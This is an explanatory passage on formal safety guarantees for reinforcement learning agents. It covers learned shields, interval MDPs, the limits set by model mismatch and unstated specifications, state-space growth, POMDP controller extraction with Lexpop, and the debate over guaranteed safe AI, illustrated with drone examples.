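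A cautious shield can prevent learning. An action the agent has never tried has a wide interval, so the shield blocks it, the agent gathers no data on it, and the interval stays wide. One remedy is an optimistic shield, which assumes the best case within the intervals. If the failure chance of an action lies between 10 and 30 percent and the limit is 20 percent, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. The standard version of the algorithm keeps the cautious shield but lets the agent ignore it at 5 percent of steps and pick at random from all actions. In two of the five test environments, agents that always obeyed the shield failed to discover better routes.

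Brorholt and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times. In an environment called crossroads, one road is safe and the other gives more reward but carries a small risk at each of 100 steps. The final policies failed in 40.1 percent of episodes without a shield and 0.0 percent with the learned shield. In another environment, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the failure rate was 99.2 percent without a shield and about 4 percent with the learned one. A shield computed from the true probabilities had a similar failure rate, 4.5 percent, but the agent earned 19.9 points with it, compared with 8.3 with the learned shield. Not knowing the probabilities therefore mostly reduced the agent's reward.

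The method worked less well at avoiding collisions between aircraft. The shield's limit was 5 percent, but the final policies failed in 8.3 percent of episodes. The other aircraft changes altitude at random, so its behaviour takes more data to learn, and the shield mostly had to fall back on the least risky actions available.

The standard version also gives up the formal guarantee, because it uses "linearly updating intervals", which adjust quickly but are not proven to contain the true probabilities. The researchers also tested intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, which do have such a proof, but these sometimes remained too wide to be useful. The agent's random actions also weaken protection during training. Brorholt and colleagues accept that some violations may be unavoidable, and their results are better described as improved safety than as proven safety.

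Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keep the guarantee throughout training, and their risk budget limits the total risk of a run. But they need a simulator in which they can sample every action in every state before training starts. With too few samples, they sometimes could not construct a shield.

### Four assumptions behind the proofs

**Possible transitions.** Both papers Galesloot co-wrote assume that engineers know which transitions can occur, though not how likely they are. Data alone can't rule out a transition, because a drone that has never drifted left in 10,000 flights may still do so on the next. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace the assumption with a milder one, that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If the lower bounds on the probabilities of the outcomes seen so far add up to more than 1 minus that minimum, any unseen outcome would have a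 probability below the minimum, so there can't be one.

How much this helps depends on the minimum. Suppose an action has always led to the same state and the engineers allow an error chance of 0.001. Ruling out any other outcome takes about 150 samples if the minimum is 5 percent, but about 7.6 million if it is one in a million. The milder assumption is practical for a slippery grid, but much less practical for rare failures in aviation.

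All three shielding methods assume that someone has labelled the unsafe states. This is easy when the dangers are holes and ghosts. For a drone, more flight data would not supply the labels, because a record of where it went doesn't show whether it should have been there.

The standard calculation treats uncertainties as independent, so the opponent can choose the worst probabilities separately for each action in each state. It can choose a strong wind in one cell and a weak wind in the next, even if the same wind blows through both. The guarantee remains valid but is more cautious than necessary. Badings and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic in many practical cases. Without it, however, the problem goes from solvable in polynomial time to NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

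Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, propose an intermediate method for cases where engineers know how the probabilities are related. Suppose the chance of displacement is *p* in open air and 2*p* at a corner. If the data put the open-air chance between 0.02 and 0.10 and the corner chance between 0.12 and 0.28, then *p* must lie between 0.06 and 0.10, and the corner chance can't exceed 0.20. Both intervals shrink without new flights. If no value of *p* fits both original intervals, the engineers have evidence that their model is wrong.

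The method then simplifies the resulting set of models, losing some precision, so that a model checker can handle it. Schnitzer and colleagues tested it on models with up to 1.7 million states and obtained substantially tighter estimates than with the standard intervals.

Hoeffding's inequality requires samples from one fixed distribution, so the environment must not change. Badings and colleagues note that this assumption can fail when a robot's motors wear out or overheat, or when it starts to rain on a self-driving car. In an interval MDP with independent uncertainties, the worst case is the same whether the opponent fixes the probabilities once or picks new ones at every step, as Suilen and colleagues explain. The guarantee therefore still holds if the probabilities vary within their intervals.

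More data reduces this tolerance. In the earlier example, the interval from 50 samples reached up to 0.33, so it would still cover a drone whose failure chance doubled from 0.05 to 0.10 in the rain. The interval from 5,000 samples stopped at about 0.08, so it would not cover that drone. The narrow interval is more useful while conditions stay the same, but a change in the weather can invalidate the proof.

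One response is to discard old data. Another is to use linearly updating intervals, which can widen again when new data contradict them. Badings and colleagues report that the second approach adapts well in experiments but has no formal guarantees. It also doesn't specify how many surprising flights an agent should see before concluding that the environment has changed, rather than attributing them to bad luck.

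Other researchers try to anticipate the change. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, warns that fixed specifications and shields can become obsolete or step in too late. His system forecasts changes in conditions and tightens the safety rules when the agent may not adapt fast enough. In a simulated motorway merge, it had fewer violations than agents with fixed rules or none. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats a situation as unsafe if the agent could not adapt to it in time. In simulated driving, this reduced violations mainly in the short periods around a change.

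## Where the guarantees stop: model, specification and scale

More flight data can correct the probabilities in a model, but they don't show whether the model includes every danger. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Jansen and their co-authors concede that a shield is only as correct as its model. The shield ensures that a drone never reaches a state marked "collision", but it can't ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle. If the model wrongly labels a state as harmless, the shield won't keep the drone out of it.

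### When the model doesn't match the world

Take the drone that has to avoid a second aircraft. Its shield needs the positions of both. In the simulation the software supplies them exactly, but a real drone might have to work them out from camera images. Suppose the other aircraft approaches with a low sun behind it:

1. The image-recognition software finds nothing in the glare and keeps the aircraft at its last known position, four cells away.
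2. The shield looks up the state "other aircraft four cells away". In the model, flying north is safe in that state, so the shield allows it.
3. The drone flies north and hits the aircraft.

The proof is correct. The shield would have blocked the move in the drone's actual state, but it looked up a different state.

Engineers can add the camera to the model by assigning a probability that each image misses the aircraft, but the guarantee then depends on that probability. Suppose the camera misses an aircraft in 1 percent of images, and the drone crashes only after three misses in a row. This happens about once in a million encounters if the misses are independent, but about once in a hundred if the same glare spoils all three images. A modeller who wrongly assumes independence underestimates the risk by a factor of 10,000, and the model checker can't detect the error.

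Learned models can also be wrong about places the agent has hardly visited. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) describes a warehouse delivery agent that trains mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the agent has never seen the forklifts that use it. Delgrange argues that probabilistic shielding and similar methods rest on strong assumptions, such as an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, and that these assumptions "collapse" in open-ended settings. As part of a research agenda that has not been tested as a working system, Delgrange proposes a verifier that would track where the model is reliable and mark the shortcut as uncertified.

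Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the main reply to such objections in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. They also show how to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most 0.1 percent at each step. A policy that provably meets its specification for 100 steps in the model will then meet it in reality with a probability of at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound falls to about 37 percent. The calculation is sound, but someone has to justify the 0.1 percent independently of the model.

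*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by a co-author of that proposal, adds that a model can be accurate without being exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. The absolute shield uses the same idea when it allows for any route the second drone might take instead of predicting one. This makes the shield more cautious, so it blocks moves that would usually have been harmless.

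The same defence includes a recommendation for a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the model predicts and switches to a more cautious controller when they differ. The switch has to come early enough for the cautious controller to keep the system safe, so some designs let the main controller act only while a safe takeover is still possible. A monitor would probably help in the warehouse, where one distant forklift is enough to show that the model is wrong. It would not help against the glare, because images of an empty sky match the model's predictions until the impact. The drone would need another kind of sensor, such as radar.

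### What the specification leaves out

Even with a perfect model, a proof covers only the requirements somebody wrote down, and some requirements are harder to enforce than others. "Never collide" is a safety property, which means that a finite record, such as the flight log up to a crash, can prove a violation. "Eventually arrive" is a liveness property, and no finite record can prove that the drone has violated it, because a drone that has hovered for an hour may still reach its destination.

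A shield that only blocks unsafe actions therefore can't make a drone arrive. It can keep arrival possible, for example by blocking detours that would drain the battery. That is enough if the agent occasionally picks at random from the allowed actions, because it will eventually try the ones that lead to the target. Without an assumption like this, the shield has to force the drone to move. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that the timing is difficult, because whenever the shield steps in, the agent might have set off by itself a moment later. One approach assigns a penalty to each intervention and each violation and weighs them against each other.

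A deadline avoids the problem. "Arrive within 30 minutes" is a safety property because a 30-minute log is enough to prove a violation, and a shield can forbid hovering once there is only just enough time left to arrive. But the model then needs a clock, which multiplies the number of states by 1,800 if it counts seconds.

Harms that nobody has formalised are a more serious gap. A drone that must not hit buildings may still fly a metre above a playground or drop its package on a road. Designers can add a rule against each harm only after they have thought of it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is a vague term with disputed borderline cases. They rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Jansen's examples are at about level 3, which covers handwritten rules for limited properties that are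 fairly easy to express.

The objection is strongest when the harm falls on something outside the system. A commenter on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* considers it feasible to prove that a program does what its owner wants, but asks how anyone could specify that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. That specification would have to list every way the rest of the world can be harmed.

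The commenter was answering Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, who had argued that engineers can design systems to be verifiable and so don't have to verify arbitrary ones. His argument works well for a delivery drone. An operator can limit its speed and confine it to corridors away from playgrounds, and a short specification then covers many harms that nobody listed. The argument is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant, whose usefulness depends on doing things its designers didn't foresee. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also suggests using AI to find gaps in a specification by generating surprising cases that it allows. This can reveal missing rules, but it can't prove that none are left.

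### Why states multiply

A model checker has to account for every combination of features. The drone's 10,000 grid positions, 8 headings, 5 speeds and 20 battery levels combine into 8 million states, and adding a second drone with the same features brings the total to 64 trillion.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reported in 2025 that the best shielding methods could handle "billions of states", but acknowledged that real applications may need far more. The figure is based on the 2020 paper by Jansen and colleagues, so it describes what was possible then.

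Continuous systems reach the limit sooner. The usual approach cuts each dimension into slices and treats every resulting cell as one state. A drone's position and velocity in three-dimensional space make six dimensions, and 20 slices in each give 64 million cells. Halving the width of the slices multiplies the number of cells by 64. If the model also includes the drone's tilt and rotation, it has twelve dimensions, and 20 slices in each give about 4,000 trillion cells.

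Cells also introduce an error, because a drone's behavior varies with its position inside the cell. Suppose a gust has a 2 percent chance of carrying the drone into the next cell from the far edge and a 10 percent chance from the near edge. An interval MDP can record the range from 2 to 10 percent, and a proof that holds for the whole range covers every point in the cell. Large cells need wide intervals, which make the result cautious. Smaller cells allow narrower intervals, but more of them are needed to cover the same space.

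In 2023, Badings and colleagues wrote that models with more than about six dimensions were still challenging for these techniques, especially when the specification needs small cells. Scale remains a problem in 2026, and Delgrange lists failure to scale to large domains as a weakness of methods that combine learning and verification.

### When the agent can't see the whole state

So far the agent has known which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives only observations, such as sensor readings. It then has to act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state.

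Suppose a drone in fog starts with a 50 percent belief that the path ahead is clear, and its sensor is right 80 percent of the time. One "clear" reading raises the belief to 80 percent, a second to 94 percent and a third to 98.5 percent. The path is either clear or blocked, but the drone can have infinitely many different beliefs about it, so the best policy may need unlimited memory of the past.

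No algorithm can determine, for every POMDP without a time limit, whether some policy reaches the goal with more than a given probability. This problem is undecidable because a POMDP can be built to check the run of any computer program. An algorithm that solved it for all POMDPs could therefore also tell whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

This rules out a method that always works, but a useful answer may still be possible in particular cases. If designers limit the agent to a fixed amount of memory, the problem becomes decidable, though Badings and colleagues warn that the resulting policy may not be the best one. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even for an agent with no memory. Designers can also use a cautious shield that allows only some of the safe actions, and researchers have built such shields for non-trivial examples.

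### Making the problem smaller

The simplest way to shrink the model is to drop features that don't matter for safety, such as the package's destination. On a grid with 10,000 possible destinations, dropping the destination makes the model 10,000 times smaller. Which features can be dropped depends on the specification. Outside temperature doesn't matter for avoiding walls, but cold weakens batteries, so a shield that guarantees enough charge for landing has to account for temperature.

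Another remedy is to let a neural network learn which situations the model can treat as the same. Researchers can then estimate how far the probabilities and rewards in this learned abstraction differ from those in the environment. According to Delgrange, current estimates are conservative and often assume that the data don't change. Once the policy changes, the agent may leave the region where the estimate applies, as it does when it takes the forklift shortcut. Badings and colleagues propose starting from a candidate policy and modelling only the states it uses. If a route touches 1 percent of the 64 million cells, 640,000 are left to check.

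A neural network can also propose the policy itself. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a study that Jansen co-wrote, do this with a method called Lexpop. It develops the earlier idea by Carr, Jansen and Topcu of extracting a small controller from a recurrent network, and works in three steps:

1. A recurrent network learns a policy by RL in a fast simulator, which the researchers generate from the POMDP.
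2. The researchers record what the network does and fit a controller with a few memory states to the record. For each memory state and observation, the controller gives the probabilities of the next action and the next memory state.
3. They combine the controller with the POMDP. No choices remain open, so the model checker Storm can compute how well the controller performs.

The third step is feasible because the controllers are small. With three memory states, a drone task with 520,000 states produces at most 1.56 million combinations of task state and memory state. The checker never has to consider the unlimited number of beliefs.

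Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT, a leading solver that works directly from the model, and gave each about 30 minutes per task. They ran Lexpop ten times and averaged the middle half of the results. The table shows the chance of reaching the goal in the three largest tasks, using whichever of their two extraction methods did better overall.

| Task | States | SAYNT, verified | Neural network, estimated | Extracted controller, verified |
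|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 80% | 100% | 99% |
| Evade | 314,000 | 58% | 85% | 84% |
| Drone | 520,000 | 40% | 61% | 58% |

The extracted controllers performed almost as well as the networks and clearly better than the older solver. On a smaller rock-collecting task with 11,000 states, SAYNT scored better, with −36.9 against −48.7. Knowing the full model is an advantage as long as the model is small enough to search.

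This is strong evidence that learning can extend the reach of verification. But the proof doesn't make the drone safe, because a policy with a verified success rate of 58 percent still fails 42 percent of the time. As with the earlier method, the proof covers only the extracted controller and requires a fully known model.

An extension of Lexpop partly addresses the problem of the model. It trains one controller for a family of POMDPs, repeatedly finding the member on which the current controller does worst and adding it to the training set. In a drone task with 3,200 variants, the controllers reached the goal with a probability of 59 percent in the worst variant, compared with 1 percent for an earlier method from the same line of research. The earlier method did better on the two families whose models had the fewest states, 86 and 380. The guarantee covers every variant in the family, but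 it applies to the real environment only if that environment is one of them.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

The shielding article cites a much more ambitious programme by Dalrymple and colleagues. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Jansen's shields have the same three parts. Alessandro Abate, who co-wrote the proposal, has also published with Jansen. But the proposal is meant for AI in general, including systems more intelligent than people, and its world models may have to include human behaviour.

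Critics doubt that anyone can build such models. Dickson objects that the proofs will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He gives the example of the Mars lander that carried the Perseverance rover. Engineers verified that its software would run correctly, but nobody proved that the craft would land. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model and a specification only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. He also considers networks with billions of parameters far too large to verify.

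Both critics use the example of DNA-making machines that would have to prove each sequence harmless. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a guarantee wouldn't require a simulation of the whole body. It might be enough to show that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. Such a test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and the author admits that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

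Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is not very convincing, because an AI could plan with a model that no human can inspect. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable, and suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead.

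Most of these criticisms don't apply to Jansen's narrower claim. He doesn't propose to prove DNA harmless or to define human harm. A shield works without access to a neural network's internals, and Lexpop replaces the network, so the network's size matters little for either. The defence of guaranteed safe AI also falls back on a narrower claim, that the approach is suitable for well-understood domains such as power grids but not for chatbots.

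The criticism that applies to Jansen's approach is that its models may not match reality. A shield still depends on an accurate model of the environment, but building one is often easier than predicting what a neural network will do in every situation. Walls can be surveyed, for example, and wind can be measured. This advantage shrinks when the danger depends on recognising objects or on what people do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research topics, but notes that sound models based on physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

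AI is making the proofs easier to produce. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a language model can safely write them because a small, trusted program rejects any that are invalid. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports, as an early sign of progress, that success rates on miniF2F, a set of mathematical problems for automated provers, rose from 26 to 63 percent within a year. Even with easier proofs, people still need a correct model of wind, cameras or forklifts.

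Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved its programme towards software. As Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA (2025) changed course after several new AI models exceeded expectations. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now focuses on tools for mathematical assurance and on cybersecurity. ARIA presents the change as a response to faster AI progress, so the change is weak evidence about whether engineers can model physical systems well enough.
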